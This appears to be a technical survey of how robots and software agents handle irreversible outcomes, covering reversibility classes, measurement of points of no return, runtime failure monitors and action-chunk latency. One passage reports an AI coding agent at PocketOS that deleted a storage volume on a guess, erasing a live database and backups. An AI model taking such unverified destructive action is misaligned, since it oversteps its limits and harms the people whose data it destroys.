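# Irreversible physical outcomes and the timing of robot plan revision

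## Why a robot often cannot undo a mistake that a software agent can

An irreversible physical outcome is a change that a robot causes and cannot undo, such as a spill, a broken object or an injury. Such outcomes limit what the robot can achieve by replanning, which means changing the remaining steps of a plan after execution has begun. Robots and software agents both replan when something goes wrong. A software agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor, a database or an email service. It can often return to a saved state before trying something else, while a robot has to continue from wherever the mistake left it.

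Suppose a robot has to carry a full glass of water from a kitchen counter to a table where someone sits. In many current designs, two programs divide the job. A planner, usually a language model that also reads images, picks the steps: grasp the glass, drive to the table, find a free spot, set the glass down. A policy turns each step into movement. It is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. The policy usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the robot executes before it runs the policy again. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes policies that prepare the next chunk during the current one, because the arm keeps moving while the network computes. So at any moment the robot has some committed actions, which are motions it will carry out before a revised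 plan can take effect. A third program, the runtime monitor, watches execution and raises an alarm when it predicts or detects failure. The alarm can stop the robot or prompt the planner to choose different steps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, built a system of this kind, called Thea, and ran it on three robot platforms. Its language model issues one command per turn, and an evaluator judges the result of every manipulation before the model issues the next one. A software agent can get this judgment from the program it runs, which exits with a code that marks success or failure. A robot gets no such code when it closes its gripper, and it may be holding the cup, the rim of the cup or nothing.

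### Going back to a saved state

An agent's software can save a snapshot before a risky step and restore it afterwards, because digital state can be copied exactly. A complete restore has to cover the running process as well as the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points to two coding-agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, that reset files with the version-control program Git but leave the running process unchanged, so the files and the process no longer match. DeltaBox saves and restores both together, within milliseconds. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's context, the text it works from, and keeps a record of earlier attempts, so the next attempt starts from the old state with more information.

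*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent believes, which its software can always roll back by truncating the context, and what the agent has changed in the world, which it can only sometimes roll back. The robot with the glass can delete the last ten seconds from its planner's context and return its arm to where it was ten seconds ago, but neither operation reverses what has happened to the water, the glass or the person at the table.

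After a mistake, a robot must also find out what state the world is now in. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) discusses a laboratory robot whose grip slips while it opens a vial. The cap may have moved and the threads may have partly disengaged, and moving the arm back would not reverse either change. The robot needs to look again or probe gently before it can choose how to continue.

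The usual argument for retrying depends on being able to undo a failed step. Wang and colleagues model a task as *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, so without checking the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With an evaluator of accuracy α and up to *k* attempts, a step succeeds with probability *pα*(1 − *rᵏ*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α is the chance that the evaluator triggers a retry. At *p* = 0.85, a ten-step task succeeds about 20% of the time without retries and more than 99.9% of the time with a perfect evaluator and up to five attempts per step.

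The formula assumes that each retry is independent and has the same chance of success. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because a good system learns from a failed attempt and does better on the next. That seems right when a robot misses a grasp, but not when it drops a glass and breaks it. Suppose that a fraction *q* of failures ends the task for good. Even with a perfect evaluator and unlimited retries, a step then succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If one failure in five ends the task, the same ten steps have at most about a 71% chance of success. *Physical AI* contains a similar formula and explicitly states that recovery must leave no hidden damage.

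### Spills, breakages, drops and contact with a person

An action is reversible if the robot can use what it has available to restore the earlier state, or one equally good for the purpose. An action is compensable if the robot cannot undo its effect but someone can make up for it by spending extra resources.

If a glass of water tips while a robot is carrying it to the table, the robot can set the glass upright but cannot gather the water from the floor. Tap water is cheap, so refilling the glass and mopping the floor make up for most of the spill, but not for the lost time or anything the water ruins, such as a letter or a laptop. How much can be recovered depends heavily on the liquid. If a robot pours the wrong reagent into a sample, it cannot separate the two, and a fresh supply of reagent does not restore the sample.

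A robot that breaks a glass cannot restore it. Another glass from the cupboard can replace an ordinary tumbler, provided that one is available and somebody sweeps up the pieces, but an heirloom has no substitute. The robot can also break itself. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting the scene, includes a burnt-out joint among its five kinds of irreversibility. This damage shortens the robot's reach in every later step, including any attempt at recovery.

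A drop is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because so much depends on where the object lands. If a plastic cup of water falls on the carpet beside the robot, the robot can pick up the cup but not recover the water. If the cup ends up under the sofa, it may be out of reach. REVERSAL-BENCH models an object that falls off the table and one that falls into a gap between two robot arms, where neither can reach it. In both cases the object may be undamaged and a person could pick it up in seconds, but the robot can no longer finish the task alone.

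When the arm strikes the person at the table, the robot can restore only the distance between them. Dry clothes, an apology or medical care, most of which people have to provide, can compensate for some of the harm but cannot undo pain or lasting injury. Even after a harmless bump, the person knows what happened and may flinch or stand up while the robot is still acting on its earlier observations of the room.

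### Late corrections and wrong ones

A late correction is the right change made when it can no longer help. *Physical AI* gives the example of an alarm that sounds after a fragile vial has broken. A moment earlier, the same alarm would have let the robot adjust its grasp. Sensing, data transfer, computation and motor movement all add delay, so an entirely accurate monitor can still be useless if its alarm comes too late. Researchers have tried to measure the point of no return, after which none of the responses considered can prevent the failure.

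A wrong correction causes damage of its own. Suppose a dispensing robot adds a dose to a sample, but the message confirming this gets lost. After a restart, the software repeats the command, and the sample now holds a double dose. Similarly, the robot with the glass might respond to a false alarm, raised during an execution that would have succeeded, by braking hard and throwing water into the seated person's lap.

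The remedies for late corrections and wrong corrections conflict. Earlier alarms make late corrections rarer, but they rest on less evidence and are more likely to be false. Checking the scene before acting guards against wrong corrections, but it uses up time in which a correction would still help. A software agent with a good snapshot mostly avoids this conflict because it can make the correction first and restore the snapshot if the correction turns out to be wrong.

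### How far the contrast holds

Many software actions cannot be undone either. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it cannot erase the first message from the recipient's memory. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, by Jacobs, describes how an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, tried to fix a credential mismatch in April 2026 by deleting a storage volume. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. In nine seconds, its command removed the live database and the newer backups, which were on the same volume. A three-month-old backup survived, and the firm slowly compensated for the remaining loss by rebuilding later bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the ability to reverse effects outside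 the agent's own memory is among the rarest in current systems.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where digital undo works and sorts tool calls into five classes. The right-hand column below applies each class to the glass of water and is only an illustration.

| Class | Condition | With the glass of water |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking at the table |
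| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state exactly | Setting the full glass back on the counter |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Mopping up and refilling |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Retrieving a cup from under the sofa |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the consequence | Injuring the person |

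An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that language models can call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools that change anything, their draft labels put only 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. These are counts of available tools and do not show how often agents use them. The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, agreed with 75, and chose a higher, less reversible class for 67.

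The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the code follows them. Another test replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, 29 of which contained a successful attack that could be linked to a particular action. A guard built on the classes would have paused before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have caught 18. The guard catches the other 11 only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak.

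The recovery experiments bear most directly on undoing, and they turned up several exceptions:

- Undoing a Git commit normally restored everything measured, but if a merge was pending, the markers of that merge disappeared.
- Deleting a newly created database table sometimes left an empty internal table behind (the database was SQLite, and the feature AUTOINCREMENT was responsible).
- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them.
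- Restoring a whole file from a snapshot erased a later edit by someone else, in every test that included one.

Waghmare and Sufi picked these small synthetic cases to probe particular claims, so the cases show that exceptions exist but are little evidence of how common they are. The erased edit applies fairly well to robots, because putting things back as they were is only right if nobody has done anything since, and people in a kitchen do things all the time. The treatment of physical effects applies less well, because the scheme puts all "physical-state changes" into R3, so moving a cup and smashing it fall in the same class. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, defines its irreversible class more carefully. The class includes physical effects only if nobody can restore them, along with digital cases such as deleted account archives and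 completed financial settlements.

Many robot errors do no harm, which also weakens the contrast. *Stow* (2025) reports on a robot that packs items into fabric storage pods in a large e-commerce warehouse. Human annotators found damage in 244 of 100,000 attempts, or 0.24%. When an insertion failed in what the developers call an unproductive cycle, the item stayed safely in the gripper and could go back in the queue. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) includes a case where a ladle's thin handle kept slipping, so the robot pulled the ladle forward and gripped the wider bowl instead. Mistakes with packaged goods are less likely to cause damage, though, and a ladle survives being dropped. Even in the glass task, the robot can miss repeatedly without harm until its fingers touch the glass.

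The difference is one of degree, and it depends on what needs restoring. A software agent mostly changes records, and it can restore them exactly if a good copy exists and nobody has acted on the change. It cannot do this when its effects reach people or when it destroys the only copy. A robot changes objects and sometimes bodies, which have no copy, so the best it can do after a real mistake is often to provide a substitute, which takes time or money. People can make irreversible mistakes less likely in both domains. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner cannot remove the consequences of an irreversible action once the agent has taken it, and that designers should change the tools or postpone such steps. For example, PocketOS could have kept its backups on another volume, and a household could give the robot a cup with a lid.

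## The last moment at which a failure can still be prevented

Suppose the robot picks up the full glass with too loose a grip. The glass starts to slip while the robot crosses the kitchen, and two seconds later it hits the floor. For part of those two seconds, the robot could still prevent the fall by tightening its fingers or lowering the glass onto a nearby surface, but after that neither action would help.

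A recording of an accident doesn't show the last moment at which it could have been prevented, because that depends on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Many studies of runtime monitors therefore use a simpler measure of timing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), for instance, divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the failed execution and counts a missed failure as 1. On ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, its monitor averages 0.33 and the earliest of the rival monitors 0.60. The new monitor clearly warns sooner, but these figures don't show whether anyone could still have saved the attempt a third of the way through. The training labels don't identify the point of no return either, because the target risk in every failed execution rises linearly from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last, regardless of when the trouble began.

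*ProTracer* (2026) dates a failure by its onset, the earliest deviation from which the execution never recovers, as when a robot moves on to placing an object it has not grasped. People can mark the onset without listing every valid way to do the task. But the onset can come before the point of no return, because a robot that never recovers may still have been able to. In the glass example, the onset is the loose grip, but for a while afterwards the robot could have put the glass down and gripped it again.

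Three studies from 2026 measure the point of no return itself, by rerunning failures with a different response.

### Replaying a failure with an emergency stop

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a task similar to carrying a glass on a tray. A robot arm moves a flat tray at its maximum joint speed, with only friction holding an object in place on top. The execution fails if the object falls off and succeeds if it stays on the tray, even if it turns.

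For each failure, the researchers identify when the object falls and the latest time at which an emergency stop would have kept it on the tray. The simulator detects a fall when the object's centre of mass drops below the tray's, and a person marks the fall in the real-world data. The researchers find the latest stopping time by binary search. They replay the trajectory and stop the arm halfway between the start and the fall. If the object stays on, they next try stopping three-quarters of the way through, and if it falls, one-quarter. They keep halving the interval until they find the last time step at which stopping saves the object.

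Each trial on the physical robot requires putting the object back and repeating the whole motion, which helps explain why the study has only 254 real trajectories, all with boxes, compared with 5,775 simulated ones, most of them with everyday objects. The advantage of the physical trials is that someone saw the object stay on the tray at the real deadlines.

Binary search is quick because it assumes a single boundary, before which every stop works and after which every stop fails. This is plausible for an object that slides faster and faster. But an emergency stop is a violent movement, and stopping a tray in mid-swing might throw off an object that would have survived a stop a moment later. The search would still find a boundary between stops that work and stops that fail, but it might not be the last one.

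A robot cannot run this search during the task, so Shangguan and colleagues trained a network to recognise that the deadline is near. They label each time step of a failed trajectory with a risk that reaches 0.5 at the last moment when stopping can still prevent the fall and 1 at the fall itself, with a smooth curve between. The intermediate values were never measured, but replacing the curve with labels that jumped in steps cut precision in simulation from 0.995 to 0.314. The network's inputs are the last five frames from two cameras, the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and hand position, its own recent risk estimates, and the object's movement relative to the tray. Without the relative movement, recall dropped from 0.995 to 0.816.

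An alarm counts as correct only if it comes before the last useful stop. A later alarm counts as a false positive, just like an alarm during a successful execution. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. For recall, only failures that raised no alarm count as misses, so a late alarm lowers precision but does not affect recall. The timeliness ratio is the time of a correct alarm divided by the time of the last useful stop. A ratio of 1 means the alarm came at the last possible moment, and a ratio of 0.1 means the robot would have abandoned the movement after a tenth of the available time. The table below shows the most precise version of the network in each setting, next to the range of the ten baseline variants.

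| Setting and method | Precision | Recall | Timeliness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PREFAIL | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.923 |
| Simulation, baselines | 0.369–0.389 | 1.000 | 0.082–0.267 |
| Real robot, PREFAIL | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.932 |
| Real robot, baselines | 0.478–0.507 | 1.000 | 0.195–0.303 |

The baselines are variants of an earlier method, Fail-Detect, which flags executions that look unlike successful ones. At this speed they flagged nearly everything, so their perfect recall means little. The comparison also favours PREFAIL somewhat, because Fail-Detect trains without examples of failure, while PREFAIL trains on many failures with labelled deadlines. The real-world test sets have only roughly 25 trajectories each, so one wrong prediction changes the accuracy by about four percentage points. PREFAIL's lead is still far too large for these reservations to erase.

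A high timeliness ratio can still leave little time to respond to an alarm. If the deadline is 0.8 seconds after a movement starts, an alarm at 93% of that time leaves the software 56 milliseconds to pass it on. Shangguan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also using the risk value to slow the arm gradually.

### Letting the policy try again from a saved state

An emergency stop can keep an object on a tray but does not complete a task. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how late a policy can still turn a failing attempt into a success. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The policy succeeded in 51.6% of the runs, and every failure was a timeout after 520 steps. They set aside 95 runs for testing, 51 of which failed.

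For each of these 51 failures, they restored the simulator to selected moments and let the policy continue from each one, normally four times, with some randomness in its actions. Without the randomness, every continuation would have repeated the original failure. The estimated recoverability is the share of continuations that succeed. They set the point of no return at the earliest tested moment after which this estimate stays at or below 0.1, which with four continuations means that none succeeded. The procedure took 3,509 continuations from 838 moments.

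The alarm uses the policy's internal activity. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once, and a simple statistical model uses them to estimate the probability of failure. The alarm sounds when the estimate reaches a threshold twice in a row.

| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median lead, in steps |
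|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

A low threshold catches most failures in time but interrupts nearly two-thirds of the successes. At the highest threshold, about one success in seven still triggers an alarm, and two-thirds of the failures get no alarm in time. The 70-step lead at that threshold covers only the failures that the monitor caught in time, so a typical failure gets less warning.

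Much of this weakness comes from the prediction itself. Before the point of no return, the model has an AUROC of 0.71 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, and guessing would give 0.5. Waiting for a clearer signal does not help much, since 83% of the sudden jumps in the predicted probability of failure came after recoverability had fallen to 0.1 or less.

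The measured deadlines are imprecise. One success in four continuations is compatible with a true success rate between about 5% and 70%. The added randomness can also move the deadline in either direction. In one execution, the original policy was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some continuations shook the arm free, so the measured deadline came later. When the arm is carrying an object, the same randomness causes extra drops and makes the situation look worse than it is.

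The time limit can also make a failure nearly impossible to prevent. Whatever the state of the scene, only 0.2% of continuations succeed with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18–23% with 200 steps left. A mug standing upright beside the microwave at step 480 may be physically fine, but the policy has run out of time to put it inside. Rogers and colleagues therefore exclude any point of no return after step 420 when they calculate the AUROC.

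### The latest checkpoint at which some response works

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, write the available responses into the definition of the deadline. Their recoverability horizon *H* is the latest saved checkpoint at which at least one response has a good enough chance of success:

*V*(*sₜ*) = max over *a* ∈ *A* of Pr(success within *B*(*t*) | *sₜ*, *a*, π, ξ)

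*H* = max{*t* ∈ *T* : *V*(*sₜ*) ≥ τ}

The symbols mean the following:

- *sₜ* is the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy at checkpoint *t*, and *T* is the set of all saved checkpoints.
- *a* is one response, and *A* is the set of responses on offer.
- π is the robot's normal policy, which carries on with the task after the response.
- ξ is the execution model, which specifies how chance affects the rest of the run. In the main experiments it adds small random disturbances to the arm's motion.
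- *B*(*t*) is the time left for the attempt, here 220 − *t* steps.
- τ is the required probability of success, normally 0.5.

*V*(*sₜ*) is therefore the recoverability of the state under the best available response. If *V*(*sₜ*) is below τ at every checkpoint, *H* is undefined and the attempt has no deadline.

To estimate the probabilities, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restore each checkpoint and run every response four times, or 16 times if the result is close to τ. For *k* successes in *K* runs, they take the lower quartile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *K* − *k* + ½. This estimate is more cautious than the share of successes, and under it two successes in four are not enough. They also checked that a restored checkpoint continues the same experiment, and all 3,000 replays reproduced the recorded trajectory exactly.

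The study compares letting the policy continue with running a scripted recovery first. In the recovery, the arm freezes, lowers and releases the object if the last gripper command calls for it, pulls back, and settles before the policy resumes. The script takes 20 or 30 steps and is the same whatever has gone wrong.

The main results come from 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, on altered versions of simulated tabletop tasks. If the policy simply continued, only 14 of the 66 failures had a recoverable checkpoint. The last such checkpoint in those 14 came at a median of step 44 out of 220. In failures with a grasp attempt and a later drop, the last recoverable checkpoint came a median of seven steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor triggered by the drop would usually have reacted too late.

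With the scripted recovery also available, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable checkpoint, and the median deadline moved to step 64. In the 13 failures with a deadline under either response alone, the script moved the deadline later by a median of 40 steps, although in two of them it came earlier. The other 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable checkpoint, so a faster alarm would not have helped unless the robot also had a better response or a better policy.

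All 262 failures in the study were timeouts in simulation, where nothing could be damaged. The horizon therefore marks when an attempt lost a reasonable chance of finishing in time, not when an object was bound to break. It fits a robot that has pushed the glass behind the toaster, where its gripper cannot reach, better than one that has dropped it. The failures that Rogers and colleagues studied were also timeouts. Of the three studies, only PREFAIL measures the deadline for preventing a physical fall.

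### Why one state can have several deadlines

In RESCUE's definition, adding a response to the set *A* cannot lower *V*, so it cannot make the deadline earlier, but replacing one response with another can. On the altered tasks, the VLA π0.5 had a recoverable checkpoint in 25 of 55 failures with either response, but the median deadline was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the scripted recovery. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT with stronger disturbances, using the script instead of continuing reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one level and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one. This could be because the script uses up time and may release an object that the policy was holding well enough.

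The deadline also depends on the time limit. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5 a fresh time budget at each checkpoint instead of the remainder of the original one, its deadlines shifted by a median of 30 steps, and the classification of 29 of the 55 failures changed. So a claim that an alarm came in time means little unless it specifies the response and the time allowed for it. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise call an alarm timely only if the repair takes effect within a recovery window estimated for the repairs they tested.

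Sometimes a failure becomes detectable only after the robot can no longer prevent it. In one experiment in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a robot arm pushes a cube across a table. A learned estimator detects an impending fall with an AUROC of up to 0.996, but the arm has no way to stop the sliding cube, so no control policy can prevent the fall. The robot would have to change its plan before the push, and afterwards the alarm can only call a person to help.

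Recoverability can also rise again after falling. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reran 20 failures with 32 continuations per checkpoint for each response. In eight of the 20, the chance of success with the scripted recovery fell and later rose by more than random variation would explain. They found no such pattern when the robot simply continued. For example, setting the glass down works while the robot is at the counter, stops working over the open floor, and works again once the glass is above the table. A binary search could miss that second opportunity because it rules out all later times after a single failed try. RESCUE therefore checks every saved checkpoint and takes the latest one that qualifies.

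Even a visible drop does not reliably mark the last moment at which a failure can be prevented. *RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery method that intervenes when the policy's sampled actions disagree, picked a dropped object up again in one execution. In another, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and the correction came only after the arm had moved on. In two other failures, the correction began with too little time left to finish the task.

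If the policy continues, every real monitor in RESCUE raises its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that have both an alarm and a horizon. But the horizon comes so early that an alarm at a random moment would also be late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. In the main setting, a monitor modelled on SAFE, which uses the policy's internal activity, had timing indistinguishable from random. A late alarm therefore counts against a monitor only if random alarms on the same executions do better.

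Episode length can also make a monitor look better than it is. Every failure in RESCUE lasted the full 220 steps and successes ended sooner, so a step counter separated the two perfectly. A monitor that counts how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole executions, but only 0.637 when scored on an early part of each task. Even a well-timed alarm may not be worth acting on, and RESCUE uses a separate cost model to assess this.

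### Changing the plan before any alarm

The deadline for preventing a failure matters most when a robot waits for an alarm before changing its behavior. In *RAYA*, Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the plan continuously as recoverability falls. They worked with a small drone and a simulated model car, both under model predictive control. This kind of controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Each plan balances competing goals, such as following a path, within hard limits.

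RAYA adds a neural network that predicts how close the vehicle will come to failure in the near future. Mahajan and colleagues trained it on simulated runs, labelling each moment with the smallest safety margin over the recovery period that starts then, *yₜ* = min(*mₜ*, *mₜ*₊₁, …, *mₜ*₊*ₕ*), where *m* is the margin at one instant and *h* is the length of the period. For the glass, *m* could be the distance between the water and the rim, and *y* the smallest such distance during the next second.

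The prediction affects the plan in two ways. First, the controller must avoid planned states whose predicted margin is too small, or accept a penalty for them. The penalty ensures that the new condition cannot leave the controller without a solution. Second, a scheduler outputs a number *w* between 0 and 1, based on the predicted margin and on signals such as how hard the motors are already working. As *w* rises, the controller keeps the same hard limits but reduces the weight of goals that can wait, down to a fixed minimum, and raises the weight of goals on which recovery depends. For example, the drone can drift sideways from its path to stay level.

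To test whether the timing matters, Mahajan and colleagues also used the same predicted margin as a filter, which corrects an action only after the controller has chosen it. They ran 4,200 simulated drone flights and 3,000 car runs per controller. A drone survived if it completed the flight without crossing its safety limits, and a car survived if it avoided spinning, sliding badly or leaving its track for long.

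| Controller | Drone survival | Car survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal controller | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Margin as a filter after planning | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Margin inside the planning | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| RAYA: margin inside the planning, plus changing weights | 40.8% | 48.7% |

The filter had no measurable benefit on the drone, although it used the same prediction. The car gained most from the changing weights. RAYA helped the drone most in moderate wind, since all the controllers coped with mild wind and all mostly failed in the strongest. Even with RAYA, more than half of the simulated runs failed.

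The results were more lopsided in the real flights. A 35-gram drone had to fly six figure-eight laps in front of two fans, either with a three-gram attachment or with a 40% cut to the command for one motor. RAYA completed all ten flights, though in one the drone touched the floor and recovered. None of the three other controllers completed any of its ten flights. The filter's attempted course corrections were infeasible 93% of the time with the attachment and 98% with the weakened motor, because the plan had already used up the thrust and steering they needed. Ten flights on one small course are not many, so the simulations are a better guide to the size of the benefit.

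When the drone's controller used the recovery weights all the time, the drone survived as often as with RAYA, but its average distance from the path grew from 0.39 to 0.54 metres. With permanent recovery weights, the car survived less often and strayed farther from its path than with RAYA.

Drones and cars do not have to hold anything, and Mahajan and colleagues say they have not yet tried tasks with a lot of physical contact. Designers would also have to choose which goals a robot may compromise. A robot carrying a full glass of water could reasonably arrive late or take a wider path to avoid a spill, but it should not move closer to the person at the table to do so.

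## Changing a plan while the robot is moving

An alarm before the point of no return helps only if it leaves the robot enough time to change its motion. After something goes wrong, the monitor takes time to gather enough evidence for an alarm, and the policy then takes time to compute new motions. Until the new motions are ready, the robot carries out the actions it has already committed to.

Liu and colleagues give the example of an object that slips inside a robot's gripper. Their system, CheckVLA, monitors each action chunk during execution and rewrites the rest of it if something goes wrong. Without a monitor, the policy can go five seconds before it receives another image, because a chunk has 50 steps and the robot takes one step every 100 milliseconds.

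| Event | Step | Time since the slip began |
|---|---|---|
| The object starts to slip | 15 | 0 s |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 20 | 0.5 s |
| The new motions take over | 23 | 0.8 s |
| The old chunk would have ended | 50 | 3.5 s |

The step numbers are illustrative, but the 0.3-second delay between the alarm and the new motions is realistic, because the policy took a median of 286 milliseconds per call.

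An object takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to fall from a height of *h* metres, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². For one metre, that is about 0.45 seconds, so a system that needs 0.8 seconds to respond cannot act before the object lands. Even if the monitor detected the drop instantly, the 0.3 seconds of computing would leave only 0.15 seconds to catch a falling glass. The robot has to make the correction while the glass is slipping but still touching its fingers.

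The slipping glass described earlier hits the floor two seconds after it starts to slip. If the robot holds it a metre above the floor, it slips for about 1.55 seconds and then falls for 0.45. If the robot starts new motions 0.8 seconds after the slip begins, it has roughly three-quarters of a second to tighten the grip or lower the glass before it falls. If the robot waits for the chunk to end, the policy gets its next image 1.5 seconds after the glass hits the floor.

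### Where the delay comes from

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measure the delay as *d* = ⌊δ/Δ*t*⌋, where δ is the time the policy takes to generate a chunk and Δ*t* is the length of one controller step. If *d* is 0, the new chunk is ready before the next step, but they consider this nearly impossible with modern VLAs. For example, the VLA π0 aims to supply a command every 20 milliseconds, but on a fast consumer graphics card it takes 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it generates any motion. A version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed still took 321 milliseconds.

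*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also includes network communication in the delay, which runs from the camera image to the arrival of the actions in the robot's control queue. Network communication matters because a mobile robot often cannot carry the hardware that a large VLA needs, so the VLA runs on another computer.

A robot could stop while the policy computes, and many systems do pause between action chunks. This works reasonably well if nothing else is moving. But *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which gravity pulls down while its software is still planning. The drone must either use energy to hold its position or deal with the new one. Similarly, stopping a robot arm would not keep a glass from slipping out of its gripper.

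Shorter chunks would give the policy new images more often, but the robot would also switch between chunks more often. Consecutive chunks can follow different strategies, and each change of strategy can make the robot jerk. Many developers compromise by having the robot execute about half of each chunk before switching to a new one.

### Noticing that the plan no longer fits

CheckVLA treats a chunk of motions as a prediction about what the cameras should show next. If the robot raises a hand holding a glass, the glass should rise too. A world model, which is trained to predict what the robot will observe if it takes given actions, makes these predictions up to eight steps ahead. Whenever a new image arrives, CheckVLA compares it with the prediction, then starts the next prediction from that image.

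A single mismatch is weak evidence of failure, since contact, a blocked view or sensor noise can also cause one. A second network therefore computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the mismatches of the last 32 steps. This takes time but makes the alarm more reliable. When Liu and colleagues replaced the score with one based only on the current mismatch, the share of failures detected in time dropped from 77.9% to 66.1%.

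To set the alarm threshold, they recorded 400 successful executions for each trained version of the system. For each execution, they took the largest value of (*rₜ* − μ*ₜ*)/σ*ₜ*, where *rₜ* is the risk score at step *t*, and μ*ₜ* and σ*ₜ* are its typical value and spread at that step in other successful executions. They sorted the 400 results from smallest to largest and called the 381st *q*. The alarm sounds when *rₜ* exceeds μ*ₜ* + *q*σ*ₜ*. At most 19 of the 400 executions would have crossed this threshold, so a new successful execution of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. In a separate test, 4.8% of 1,800 successful executions triggered one.

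The monitor needs to take the robot's commands into account. With the same 5% target for false alarms, a version that predicted the next images from earlier images alone caught only 48.6% of failures in time. A version trained on mismatched pairs of actions and outcomes caught 37.9%. This makes sense, because water moving towards the rim of a glass is normal when the robot is pouring and alarming when it is carrying the glass to a table.

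A policy's own confidence is a poorer guide, at least if the system measures it only when the policy issues a chunk. In a test without artificial disturbances, a quarter of executions combined a confident policy with a high risk score from the world model, and these accounted for 48.4% of all failures. Measuring confidence again at every new image would take about 382 extra policy calls per execution, and even the best such method caught only 73.1% of failures in time. A typical policy call also takes nearly three times as long as one step of the robot, whereas CheckVLA's monitor usually needs about 12 milliseconds.

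### Joining the new motions to the old ones

By the time a new chunk is ready, the robot has moved from where it was in the policy's last observation. Black and colleagues describe a case in which the old chunk takes the robot over an obstacle and the new one takes it under. If the robot switches as soon as it can, it has to jump from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths softens the jump but can steer the robot into the obstacle. If the robot is carrying a full glass of water, a jump may also spill the water, even if the new path is better.

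Real-time chunking resembles filling in the missing part of a photograph. The policy starts with random numbers and turns them into a chunk over several rounds of computation. In each round, the method pulls the first *d* actions towards the committed actions, because the robot will carry those out anyway. It pulls later actions towards the old chunk with decreasing strength, and leaves actions beyond the end of the old chunk free. For example, in a 16-action chunk with a delay of four steps, the first four actions stay fixed, the next seven can differ more and more from the old plan, and the last five are new.

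Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with the VLA π0.5, in 480 trials of tasks such as folding shirts and plugging in network cables. They used the normal delay and delays 100 or 200 milliseconds longer. As the delay increased, throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time, did not fall with real-time chunking but fell steadily when the robot paused between chunks. With the extra delay, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot oscillate enough to trigger its protective stop.

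When the robot could retry, pausing often led to a similar final score but took longer. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in lighting a candle with a match, the only task without retries. This suggests that switching smoothly between plans matters more when a mistake is final. But real-time chunking also led to better final scores in making a bed, where the robot could retry, so the difficulty of the candle task may explain part of the advantage.

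Real-time chunking keeps the motion continuous without shortening the delay. The committed actions still happen, even if the glass is already slipping. Staying close to the old chunk is also a drawback when the old chunk is the problem. CheckVLA therefore varies how much of the old chunk it keeps. In each round of computation, it mixes two directions of change:

*v* = (1 − *W*)*v*ₙₑᵥᵥ + *Wv*ₒₗₔ

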